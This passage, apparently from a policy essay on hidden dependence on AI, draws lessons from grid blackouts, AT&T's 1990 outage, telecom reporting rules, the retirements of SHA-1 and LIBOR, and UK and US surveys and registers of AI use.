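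The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which was responsible for monitoring the wider region, was still receiving accurate data from FirstEnergy's other software. But a MISO analyst had turned off the automatic timer on a program that estimates the condition of the grid, to fix a different fault, and had gone to lunch without turning it back on. A colleague noticed, but wrong information about a line in southern Ohio then kept the program from producing an answer. MISO's tools were fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

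At 15:42, FirstEnergy's staff considered a cold reboot, which meant shutting down the whole control system and restarting it. They decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and the operators would have had even less information during the reboot. The staff and the software's supplier later concluded that only a cold reboot would have fixed the fault. FirstEnergy carried one out early the next morning, and the alarms worked again. Much like the manager of the imagined department with the faulty letter-sorting model, the staff did not discover that they needed to stop the system until they most depended on it.

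When the Sammis–Star line failed, its power immediately shifted to other lines. Automatic switches called protective relays disconnect a line when its current is high and its voltage is low, which usually indicates a short circuit. A heavily overloaded grid can produce the same readings, so relays disconnected lines that had no fault, which pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

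The alarm failure was one of several causes. The three lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 had each touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, and the first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. The company had also failed to study how vulnerable its network was. But without the alarms, the operators lost an hour in which they could have acted. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed could have averted the blackout. That is about 2.4% of the demand in the area the blackout eventually affected.

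### From voluntary rules to enforceable ones

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) wrote the reliability rules in force that day. The industry had founded it in 1968 in response to an earlier blackout. On 9 November 1965, a relay in Ontario disconnected one of five lines that carried power towards Toronto, because the flow had exceeded the relay's setting of 375 MW. The operating staff did not know the setting. The other four lines failed within 2.5 seconds, and the disturbance spread, cutting power to about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States for up to 13 hours.

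NERC set standards and checked whether utilities followed them, but it could not enforce them. It relied on peer pressure and on each utility's interest in having reliable neighbours. A utility that neglects its lines can black out itself as well as others, but like the deployers in the earlier calculation, it bears only part of the damage. Utilities that did badly in an audit did not have to fix the problems, and NERC could not effectively track whether anyone acted on the recommendations made after each blackout. For example, after lines in the western United States sagged into trees in 1996, investigators urged utilities to pay more attention to the land beneath their lines. Seven years later, trees beneath FirstEnergy's lines contributed to a much larger blackout.

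The task force considered the most important of its 46 recommendations to be that Congress make the standards mandatory, with penalties. NERC already supported this, and bills to enact it were already before Congress. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) the power to approve and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC to write them, and the first became binding in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

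Governments ended up with more power over the electricity grid than they had when people depended on it less. But they took 40 years after the 1965 blackout to pass the law, and much of the knowledge they needed was available well before they acted on it.

### Running a system whose parts will fail

Grid operators assume that equipment will break without warning. Their basic rule, the *N-1 criterion*, is that a grid must be able to lose its most important component without overloading the others. Suppose three identical lines supply a city and each can carry 500 MW. Together they could carry 1,500 MW, but the rule allows only 1,000, so that if one fails, the other two can carry the full load and nobody loses power.

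One more failure, though, would now leave the city with a single line, which could not carry 900 MW. NERC's rules gave operators at most 30 minutes to make the grid secure again. In this example they would have to reduce the flow to 500 MW, perhaps by starting power stations inside the city. FirstEnergy's grid no longer met the N-1 criterion after the Harding–Chamberlin line failed at 15:05, an hour before the cascade. The 30-minute limit was short enough to require action before the cascade, but the operators did not know they had lost the line.

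N-1 planning protects against one failure at a time, so it gives less protection against common-mode failure, in which several components fail together because they share a flaw. Trees had been neglected along all three of FirstEnergy's lines, and both of its servers ran the same program, which stalled. Some operators therefore plan for two simultaneous losses in cases such as two lines on one tower, which a single lightning strike could disable.

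When spare capacity isn't enough, operators can resort to *load shedding*, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. NERC required equipment that would automatically disconnect at least 25 to 30% of demand in stages as the frequency fell. Operators can also shed load by hand. On 2 July 1996, voltage collapsed around Boise, Idaho, causing a blackout that affected 2 million people in the western United States and beyond. Similar conditions returned the next day, but an operator contained the disturbance by cutting off some customers as the voltage began to fall.

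Load shedding works much less well once a cascade is under way. In 2003 automatic equipment in New York disconnected more than 10,000 MW, yet most of the state lost power. By then the northeast had separated from the rest of the grid and had too little generation, and protective settings shut down many power stations before the shedding could restore a balance. Earlier inquiries had found that operators were reluctant to cut customers off, even when the whole system was in danger. The task force wanted the law to protect operators who shed load under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation.

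The grid's equivalent of a fallback is its procedures for restoring power. After a complete blackout, operators have to perform a *black start*. Most power stations need electricity from outside to run their pumps and controls before they can generate any. A few, often hydroelectric, can start alone. Operators use these to energise a line, start a larger station and reconnect customers in small blocks, keeping supply and demand in balance at each step. They then join the separate live areas. Operators in New York and Ontario had an easier task in 2003 because an area with about 5,700 MW of demand, around the hydroelectric stations at Niagara and on the St Lawrence river, had stayed on, and they rebuilt from there.

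### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost their entire mainland grids on 28 April 2025, despite having detailed technical rules, professional grid operators and coordination with the rest of Europe. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the coordination calculations had rated the system N-1 secure that morning, meaning it should withstand the loss of any single component. Power took about 12 hours to return in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

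The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was Europe's first from excessive voltage. Power stations can help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the energy that sustains electric and magnetic fields in equipment. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) explains that each generator that disconnected reduced this absorption, which raised the voltage at its neighbours, and they then disconnected too. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence. Spain lost 355 MW of generation in Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 MW in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across several provinces one second after that. By 12:33:21, the AC lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

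Several of the normal safeguards did little good or made matters worse. Automatic load shedding operated but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, and removing demand can raise voltage further. Earlier in the day, operators had switched in 11 more lines to calm power surging back and forth across the grid. That worked, but *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) notes that it also worsened the overvoltage. Many generators also had protective settings that disconnected them sooner than the rules allowed or the grid could tolerate.

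The rules had gaps. Spain allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which generators began to disconnect. Portugal's limit was 420. Most of Spain's renewable plants ran in a mode that did not respond to changes in voltage. Conventional plants were required to help control voltage, but ENTSO-E found that some did not meet the requirements and faced no economic consequence. Local network companies also had a hidden dependency, because the stability of their networks rested partly on small solar installations whose output they could not monitor live. Many of these installations disconnected during the collapse.

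Europe's system for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts for more than 30 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, shows that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its standard level for only 16 seconds before the collapse. None of the earlier oscillations met the criteria for an incident either. The scale is meant for reporting incidents, not for running the grid, but an organisation that looked only at reported violations would have had little warning that morning.

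There had been other warnings before the blackout. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, describes persistent high voltage in Spain and frequent disconnections. It also reports that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled for the day of the blackout than for any earlier day in 2025. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review and supplied some of its data, and they have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's decisions. But ENTSO-E's panel, led by experts from unaffected countries, also found weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage.

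### What case histories can and cannot prove

Case histories can show how something can happen. In the 2003 blackout, for example, trained operators did not notice that their main warning system had failed. It is harder to determine how much each cause contributed. *Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026), following an analysis by Bialek, attributes the Iberian blackout to uncontrolled voltage and not to the oscillations before it, while ENTSO-E includes the oscillations among many interacting factors. Good evidence can also be hard to get. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that investigators had significant difficulty obtaining high-quality data from several Spanish companies.

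The larger problem is that people mostly study disasters. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and one staff member told investigators this was not unusual. The danger from any one failure would look modest if the alarms had failed on 20 earlier days without a blackout, but serious if they had failed on only two. Studying only the day of the blackout can't show how often they failed without causing one, which is why near misses such as 3 July 1996 are so useful. Histories of lock-in have a similar bias. Japan's frequency split is famous because it lasted, while few people outside the industry know that Ontario changed its frequency.

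It is also hard to tell whether a reform worked. Since 2003, utilities have become subject to enforceable rules, but they have also improved their software and training. Very large blackouts are rare anyway. Under mostly voluntary arrangements, 38 years passed between the great northeastern blackouts of 1965 and 2003, so two decades without one under mandatory standards would prove little.

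## What telephone networks and technical standards show

Telephone networks depended on software earlier than most other infrastructure, so their failures resemble AI failures more closely than a power line touching a tree does. American regulators also required telephone companies to report every large failure, so researchers can compare whole years as well as single disasters. Technical standards are hard to retire for a different reason. A standard exists only in the equipment and contracts that follow it, and many independent owners have to change theirs.

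### One error in 114 switches

For nine hours on 15 January 1990, about half of the calls on AT&T's long-distance network failed. At the time, AT&T carried more than 70% of American long-distance traffic. Its network used 114 large computers, called switches, to route calls. The switches exchanged messages about incoming calls and available switches over a separate signalling network. In mid-December, AT&T had installed new software on all 114 switches to make them react to these messages faster.

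Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, passes on an explanation by Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development. Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, adds what happened to the backup equipment. The fault spread in five steps:

1. Equipment connected to a switch in New York developed a fault. The switch stopped taking calls for four to six seconds while it reset the equipment, and it notified the other switches.
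2. The New York switch then began sending calls again. Under the old software it would first have sent a message that it was working, and the other switches would have checked. Under the new software, the first call served as the notice.
3. A switch that received this call began updating its records to show that New York was available. If a second call arrived within about a hundredth of a second, the software overwrote data it needed, and the processor shut down to reset itself.
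4. A backup processor took over. It ran the same software, so another pair of closely spaced calls made it reset too, and the switch lost contact with the signalling network.
5. When this switch recovered, it sent out its own waiting calls, which caused the same failure in its neighbours.

Most of these steps were precautions. Seese explained that a switch shut itself down to avoid spreading a problem, but each recovery set off more failures. Protective relays had a similar effect in the 2003 blackout, when they disconnected healthy lines, which overloaded the rest.

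Burke attributes the error to one misplaced "break" instruction. When a second call arrived during the update, the instruction made the program exit a larger block of code than intended, so it skipped processing the call and overwrote the data. BTW Media, which reconstructs the outage from AT&T's technical explanation and press reports, cautions that this detail comes from later accounts, not from AT&T.

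When their standard procedures failed, AT&T's engineers suspended traffic on the backup signalling links. This reduced the flow of messages enough for the switches to recover, and service was back by about 11:30 p.m. The next day AT&T returned to the previous software while it reproduced the error in a laboratory and corrected it. This rollback avoided most of the dangers that Sculley and colleagues describe, because AT&T controlled every switch and the new software was only a month old, so other systems had had little time to adapt to it.

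The number of lost calls is less certain than the cause. According to AT&T figures quoted in postings to an online telecoms digest (Tamkin, Donaldson and colleagues, 1990), the network handled 148 million calls that day and completed 83 million, or 56%. But 25 to 30 million calls failed on an ordinary business day, for reasons such as a busy line or the caller giving up. The outage therefore added perhaps 35 to 40 million failures, and many of those must have been people redialling. A contemporary press estimate put the blocked calls at 50 million. The damage could have been greater on another day, because banks, government offices and many businesses were closed for a public holiday (*Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*, *New York Times*).

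### Spare capacity and diversity

AT&T's network had plenty of spare capacity. Each call had up to 14 possible routes, and each switch had a second signalling processor. But the network lacked diversity, meaning alternatives that don't share the same flaw.

Suppose a processor fails on one day in 1,000. If two such processors fail independently, both will fail on the same day only once in a million days. But if a tenth of each processor's failures come from a shared software error that always stops both, they will fail together about once in 10,000 days, or roughly 100 times as often. A third processor running the same software would hardly help, because the error would stop that one too.

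AT&T's customers did have a more diverse alternative in its rivals MCI and Sprint, which they could reach by dialling an access code. Sims (1990), in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, reported that AT&T's operators at first refused to give out the codes, even to callers who asked, and relented later in the day. One business asked AT&T to move its toll-free number to a competitor, but AT&T's engineers could not make the connection. (AT&T's own explanation to its staff was that restoring the network took priority over such requests.)

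The rivals also became overloaded as AT&T's customers turned to them. If AT&T carried 70% of the traffic and lost half of it, the other companies would have had to carry more than twice their usual traffic to make up the loss. A different network is therefore of limited use in a large failure unless it also has spare capacity, which a small competitor has little reason to pay for.

Separate companies don't guarantee diversity either. In 1991 a series of outages hit local telephone companies in several parts of the United States. Time magazine reported that the affected areas all used the same type of signalling system, and that its maker, DSC Communications, had blamed flaws in its own software. A customer who switched between these companies would still have depended on DSC. Similarly, two AI products from different firms may depend on the same model.

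### Making companies report their failures

Nobody knew how common such failures were, not even the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, so Congress's auditors at the GAO had to ask the companies. Their 1993 report, *Interruptions of Telephone Service*, counted 1,006 outages in 1990 and 1991 that lasted at least 15 minutes and affected at least 10,000 customers. Software caused only 198 of them, but these accounted for 37 million of the 69 million customers affected. One outage in 1990 accounted for 21.7 million of those 37 million. Without it, software's share would still have been about a third.

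In February 1992 the FCC made outage reporting compulsory. A telephone company had to notify the FCC within 90 minutes of the start of any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers and lasted 30 minutes or more, and send a full report within 30 days. Companies reported 54 outages in the first six months. The auditors' survey had found 43 of that size in the same months of 1991 and 24 in 1990, but the increase could reflect better record-keeping as well as worse service. The FCC later lowered the threshold to 30,000 customers.

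The full report had to identify the root cause and assess whether any recognised good practice would have prevented the outage. An industry council used the reports to revise its recommendations, such as keeping duplicate power supplies and signalling links physically apart. According to the FCC's *New Part 4 of the Commission’s Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications* (2004), this process had produced more than 700 voluntary recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security credited the reports with contributing to "vast improvements in system reliability".

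Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides some independent support for that. He analysed the reports from April 1992 to March 1994 and found that the telephone network had been available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. Software caused 44 outages, which affected an average of about 118,000 customers each, or 5.2 million in all. The auditors' figure for the previous two years was 37 million, or 15.3 million without the largest outage.

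The apparent improvement is large, but it can't all be attributed to the reporting rule. Kuhn's data left out smaller outages, one or two disasters can dominate any two-year total, and companies had their own reasons to improve their software after 1990. There was also no similar group of companies exempt from the rule to serve as a comparison.

Kuhn's analysis also shows why reports on many failures are more useful than the story of one. Of the 44 software failures, 31 happened while a system was recovering from some other problem. The error in AT&T's switches was therefore typical in that respect. Someone who knew only about the 1990 outage might conclude that automatic recovery does more harm than good. Kuhn found the opposite: about half the software in a telephone switch existed to detect and correct errors, and he thought this was one reason the network was so dependable. Software accounted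 for just 2% of the service time that customers lost. (Overloads accounted for 44%, although his data overstate their effect by counting everyone an overloaded switch served.)

Telephone companies would have preferred voluntary reporting. ATIS (2004), a submission from their standards body, argued for an industry-led scheme. But the FCC had already tried voluntary reporting with mobile, satellite and other companies that the 1992 rule did not cover. In one phase of the trial, it asked 28 companies to file a report every month, even if they had had no outage. On average 17.5 did so, and critical fields were blank in most reports. The FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004) concluded that compulsory reporting was the only reliable way to get the information.

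The new rules covered mobile and satellite services and measured outages in *user-minutes*, the number of users potentially affected multiplied by the length of the outage. Companies had to report any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and reached 900,000 user-minutes, such as one that affected 30,000 people for half an hour. They also had to state whether a lack of diversity had contributed to the outage.

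By then the United States had 159 million mobile subscribers and 181 million fixed-line users, so the rule was years behind the way people made calls. It did not cover internet telephony until 2012. The FCC (2012) explained that before then it could not tell how well internet telephone providers were meeting their duty to connect emergency calls.

The 2004 rules also made the reports confidential, because terrorists might use them to find weak points. The FCC had earlier praised public access for letting companies learn from one another's failures. The agency still used the reports to advise the industry, and it now shares them with other public agencies, but outside researchers can no longer repeat Kuhn's study with newer reports.

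### The right to attach, connect and leave

Outage reports help people find faults. Three other telecoms rules made it easier to replace one part of the system without replacing the rest.

For decades AT&T forbade its customers to attach equipment it had not supplied. In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked a two-way radio to a telephone line. AT&T then required customers to connect such equipment through its own protective device. In the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with technical tests and standard plugs. Customers could then buy answering machines, fax machines and modems from any maker whose products met the tests. The rule allowed people to change a telephone without asking the network's owner, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the success of these products, because cheaper electronics would have encouraged them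 anyway.

*Interconnection* rules require telephone companies to carry calls to and from one another's customers. Without them, a new company with 1% of subscribers could connect its customers only to one another. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 imposed this duty on all American carriers. In terms of Arthur's lock-in model, interconnection lets a small company share in the gains from wide adoption. It also gives failures more ways to spread, which was one reason the FCC began asking about diversity.

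*Number portability* lets customers keep their telephone number when they change company. In 1990 the digits after "800" in an American toll-free number determined which long-distance company carried the call, so a business that left AT&T usually had to give up a number it had spent years advertising. From May 1993, carriers looked up the number in a shared database instead. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI lowered their toll-free prices in response, which suggests that they had been charging more to customers who couldn't easily leave. But prices are indirect evidence about resilience, because a customer who can switch carriers over several weeks can't necessarily switch during an outage. Every carrier also came to depend on the shared database.

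The right to attach equipment also makes oversight harder, because once anyone can plug in anything, the network's owner no longer knows what depends on the line.

### Britain's telephone switch-off

In 2017 BT, Britain's former state telephone monopoly, announced that it would close its old network by the end of 2025 and carry calls over the internet. BT describes the old network as increasingly unreliable, so keeping it indefinitely would also have been unsafe.

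The old telephone lines carried telecare alarms for roughly 1.8 million people, mostly older or disabled, who can press a button, often on a pendant, to call for help. Some alarms send tones that a digital line may not carry properly. The old lines also took power from the telephone exchange, so they worked during a power cut, whereas a digital line needs a working router in the home. Councils, housing associations and private firms had supplied many of the alarms, and telephone companies had no complete list of their users.

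In late 2023, telecare alarms failed in several serious incidents after telephone companies moved customers to digital lines. That December, the main companies agreed with the government to pause compulsory moves unless they could protect telecare users. In May 2024, BT delayed the closure of its old analogue network to 31 January 2027. In December 2025, Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for failures that put telecare customers at risk, including disconnecting some who had not responded to its messages.

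Fewer than 1.5 million lines were still on the old network in late September 2026 (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*). Openreach, the BT subsidiary that runs the lines, will give the remaining households a limited emergency telephone service in January instead of cutting them off. It began piloting the service in April (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach Pilot Emergency UK Phone Lines for 2027 Analogue Switch-Off*) and has since decided to keep their broadband running too, where technically possible. The service will cost telephone companies at least £35 a month per line before tax, more than a modern replacement, which gives them a reason to finish the move and makes the stopgap less likely to become permanent.

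Business lines will get no such protection. They include lines for payment terminals, alarms and emergency telephones in lifts, and their owners may have forgotten some of them. In October, less than four months before the closure, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare and the digital switchover* (2026) gave housing providers guidance on protecting telecare users. Telecompaper's *UK telecoms minister calls on operators to ensure safe PSTN shutdown* (2026) reports that the minister, Ian Murray, has asked the heads of BT, Virgin Media and KCOM for assurances that they will complete the work safely.

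The network's closure had been public for six years before the pause. Even so, some dependencies came to light only when companies began moving people off it. The extra 13 months were valuable because the old network still worked and could protect people while the search for dependencies continued. It is too early to judge the result, since the remaining lines probably include many of the hardest cases.

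### IPv6

Unlike Britain's old telephone network, which has one main owner, the internet has no owner. Each device on it needs an address, and the original system, IPv4, uses 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers published a successor, IPv6, in December 1995. It uses 128 digits, which allows more addresses than anyone is likely to need. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011.

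The move from IPv4 to IPv6 is still unfinished three decades after IPv6 appeared. In 2025, a little under half of Google's users reached it over IPv6. The move involves practically the whole internet, with billions of devices and tens of thousands of separately run networks. Governments have ordered their own agencies to adopt IPv6, but no authority can order everyone to do so.

IPv4 and IPv6 can't communicate directly. A company that used only IPv6 would lose contact with everyone who still relied on IPv4, so early adopters have had to run both. They pay for the new system and save little on the old one until almost everyone else has switched to IPv6.

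People who couldn't leave IPv4, or didn't want to, found adequate ways to keep using it. The most important is address translation, which lets a household or a whole company share one public address. Organisations can also buy spare IPv4 addresses from one another. Like Japan's frequency converters, these measures make it easier to keep the old standard. Running a service from behind a shared address is harder, but staying with IPv4 has been a reasonable choice for many network owners. This fits Liebowitz and Margolis's view that an old standard may persist without anyone having missed a worthwhile improvement.

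### SHA-1

SHA-1, a hash function that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, had a more serious defect. NIST published it in 1995, and websites came to use it in certificates, the digital documents that let a browser check that a site is genuine. The check is safe only if nobody can make two different files with the same fingerprint. Otherwise an attacker could get a harmless certificate approved and transfer the approval to a fraudulent one.

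Finding such a pair by trial should take about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed how to do it in about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer. That was still too much computation to carry out, but it was a clear warning. NIST told American government agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new digital signatures by the end of 2010, then extended the deadline to the end of 2013. In early 2014 more than nine in ten secure websites still used it.

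Browser makers then forced the change. In November 2013 Microsoft announced that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates from websites in 2017, and the next year Google said that Chrome would show increasingly prominent warnings. The companies that issue certificates agreed to stop issuing SHA-1 ones from January 2016. Chrome and Firefox began rejecting them early in 2017, and Microsoft's browsers followed in May. In February 2017, researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced the first two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Websites had abandoned SHA-1 only shortly before that, 12 years after the warning.

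Some users couldn't move by the deadline. Facebook estimated in 2015 that 3 to 7% of browsers in use couldn't handle the replacement, mostly on older devices in poorer countries. It proposed special certificates for these users, but the industry did not adopt the idea. The payments company Worldpay had about 10,000 terminals that needed SHA-1, and in 2016 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, allowed Worldpay a few more short-lived SHA-1 certificates. Companies could also keep SHA-1 on their internal systems for a time.

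Outside the web, SHA-1 has lasted much longer. Git, which most programmers use to track changes to their code, identifies files by their SHA-1 fingerprints. Its developers added protection against the known attack and support for a newer hash function, but most existing projects still use SHA-1. Browser makers can't force those projects to switch, as they did with websites. NIST has given the government until the end of 2030 to remove SHA-1 from its remaining systems.

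### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an average of the interest rates at which large banks estimated they could borrow from one another. Lenders used it to set payments on mortgages, company loans and derivatives with a total face value of more than $300 trillion, though the interest that depended on it was far smaller. In 2012 regulators fined Barclays for manipulating its estimates, and they later fined other banks. The underlying problem was that banks no longer made many of the loans whose interest rates they were estimating.

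In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced that the FCA would not persuade or compel banks to supply the estimates used to set LIBOR after 2021, which gave the market a deadline. American regulators told banks to stop writing new LIBOR contracts by the end of 2021. Most versions of the rate ended then, and the main dollar versions ended in June 2023.

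New contracts were easier to change than old ones. Some bonds could switch to a different interest rate only if every holder agreed, which was practically impossible to arrange. Many contracts had a fallback that kept the borrower paying the last published rate if LIBOR was unavailable, but it was meant for a gap of a few days. After a permanent closure, it would have turned a variable-rate loan into a fixed-rate one.

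In 2022 Congress passed a law replacing LIBOR in American contracts that had no workable fallback. The new rate, SOFR, is based on actual overnight loans and is usually a little lower, so the law added a fixed amount to make up the typical difference. For three-month dollar LIBOR this was 0.26161 percentage points. If SOFR was 5%, a borrower who had agreed to pay LIBOR plus 2% would pay about 7.26%. In Britain the FCA ordered the publication of a "synthetic" LIBOR, calculated by formula from the new rates, for contracts that nobody had been able to change. The last synthetic rates ended in September 2024.

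### Why some retirements finished

| | IPv4, replaced by IPv6 | SHA-1 in web certificates | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Successor published in 1995 | Attack published in 2005 | Manipulation exposed in 2012 |
| Outcome | Still in wide use | Browsers rejected it in 2017 | Ended in 2024 |
| Installed base | Billions of devices | More than nine in ten secure websites in 2014 | Contracts worth over $300 trillion |
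| Who could compel change | Nobody across the whole internet | Browser makers | Financial regulators and legislatures |
| Help for those who could not move | Shared addresses, with no end date | A few short-lived certificates | Synthetic rates and a replacement set by law |

A few organisations controlled something that every user of LIBOR or a web certificate needed, which explains the difference better than size does. LIBOR had an enormous installed base and still ended. The FCA could stop supporting the estimates from which it was calculated. Browser makers did not have to persuade each website, because a site loses most of its visitors if the main browsers reject its certificate. SHA-1's survival in Git supports this explanation, because the hash function had the same weakness there but no one was in a position to refuse it.

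It also mattered whether one user could move before the others. A website could replace its SHA-1 certificate and keep nearly all its visitors, but one that gave up IPv4 would have lost about half. Among the temporary arrangements, synthetic LIBOR and Worldpay's certificates had end dates, while address translation can continue indefinitely and has made the move to IPv6 less urgent.

Another part of the explanation is probably that SHA-1 and LIBOR did more harm than IPv4, so people had a stronger reason to leave them. But evidence of harm did not produce a quick response on its own. More than eight years passed between Wang's attack and Microsoft's announcement, and five between the Barclays fine and Bailey's speech. Three standards are too few to measure how much each factor contributed.

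A firm deadline also works best when people can tell that it applies to them. Any visitor to a website could see that its certificate used SHA-1, and Chrome's warnings gave site owners a reason to check. But the owner of a lift in Britain may not learn that its emergency telephone used the old network until the line stops working.

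## What surveys and registers show about hidden dependence on AI

Organisations often cannot tell which AI models they rely on by inspecting their own systems, because a model may run in somebody else's data centre, inside a product bought for another purpose. Researchers and regulators have therefore mostly had to ask organisations, through surveys or through registers that some governments require them to keep. Surveys and registers have shown a great deal of dependence on outside suppliers, but neither is good at finding dependence that nobody in the organisation knows about.

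### British financial firms

The most informative surveys cover British finance. The Bank of England has run four with the Financial Conduct Authority since 2019. The third, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), reports the answers of 118 firms. Three-quarters used AI, and they classed a third of their uses as third-party, up from 17% in 2022.

That survey asked firms how well they understood the AI in their operations, whether they had built it or bought it. Only 34% said they understood it completely. Another 46% said they understood it partially, largely because they knew less about other companies' models than about their own. Firms also expected embedded or "hidden" models to be among the three fastest-growing risks over the next three years.

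Much of the AI reported in those answers was older technology. The most common type, with 32% of uses, was gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. A bank can train such a model on its own records and keep it. Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models, made up 17% of uses.

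By the fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) describe the main changes. "Materiality" is a firm's own rating of how much a system matters, for example because of the money or number of customers involved.

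| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |

The rise in the third-party share of high-materiality systems from 35% to 53% is the most striking result, but it is easy to overinterpret. The total number of high-materiality systems also rose, so the number from third parties must have grown by at least half. However, the number of firms surveyed grew by two-thirds, so the average respondent may have had no more of these third-party systems than before. Ten firms also accounted for 43% of all the systems reported, so a few large institutions strongly affect the percentages.

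The regulators warned that changes in the sample and scope limit comparisons between years. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) noted when the survey opened that taking part was voluntary. The results also depend heavily on which firms are sampled. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites another survey, from early 2025, in which only 21% of finance and property firms had adopted AI. Larger firms adopt AI more often, and the regulators' sample probably includes more of them. Larger firms are also the most likely to employ people who can trace a model, so hidden dependence may well be worse at small firms that buy all their software.

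The 2026 respondents' answers about their own knowledge are more useful than the adoption figures. According to Wraight, 77% reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed, but only 24% reported it for third-party systems. About 81% relied on contracts and vendors' assurances. The most common governance difficulty, chosen by 54%, was applying model risk management (documenting, testing and rechecking models) to vendors' models. Banks developed this practice largely for models they could inspect.

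Many more firms had written AI policies than regularly checked their AI systems. DIGIT reports that 94% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. Without monitoring, a firm is unlikely to notice a fault that causes no obvious error.

The answers about decisions are more reassuring. Of the same 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents (systems that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal), but only 2% had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as making payments or approving customer outcomes. Most agents supported decisions that people made. That limits the harm one bad answer can do, but it doesn't prevent dependence, since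 DWP's letter tool also only supports decisions and the imagined department still could not do without it.

These answers cover only systems that firms knew they had, and even those are hard to classify. The 2024 survey defined a use as third-party if an outside company did most of the development or deployment. A bank that wrote its own software around another company's language model could reasonably have called that software internal, though it would stop working if the provider withdrew the model.

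Evidence from other countries is thinner. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from a survey project by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance with partners including the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, describes an "empirical blind spot" among policymakers about AI's value and its risks, including dependence on critical suppliers.

### The US government's inventories

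A compulsory register does not depend on volunteers. In December 2020 a presidential order required most US federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year and to publish what they could. The 2024 inventory, as first published, had more than 1,700 entries from 37 agencies. The GAO found that reported uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

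The accuracy of the entries depends on how well each agency searches for its own uses of AI. In December 2023 the GAO reported that 15 of the 20 inventories it examined were incomplete or inaccurate. Two months later it looked at the Department of Homeland Security, which had listed two uses of AI in cybersecurity. One of them was not AI, and the department had no step for checking whether the uses it listed were AI.

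The bigger gap was deliberate, because the 2020 order exempted AI inside common commercial products, giving word processors and navigation software as examples. This spared agencies from listing every spellchecker and telephone. The exemption omitted little of importance at the time, but a word processor can now contain a language model that drafts an official's letters. The 2024 inventory covered some everyday products, but mostly under broad headings with little detail. Military and intelligence uses also stay off the public lists.

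### The EU's registers of suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for information technology services. For services that support a critical or important function, it must also record whether another supplier could take over, whether an exit plan exists and what would happen if the service stopped. These details are close to what matters for correctability, and few other registers include them.

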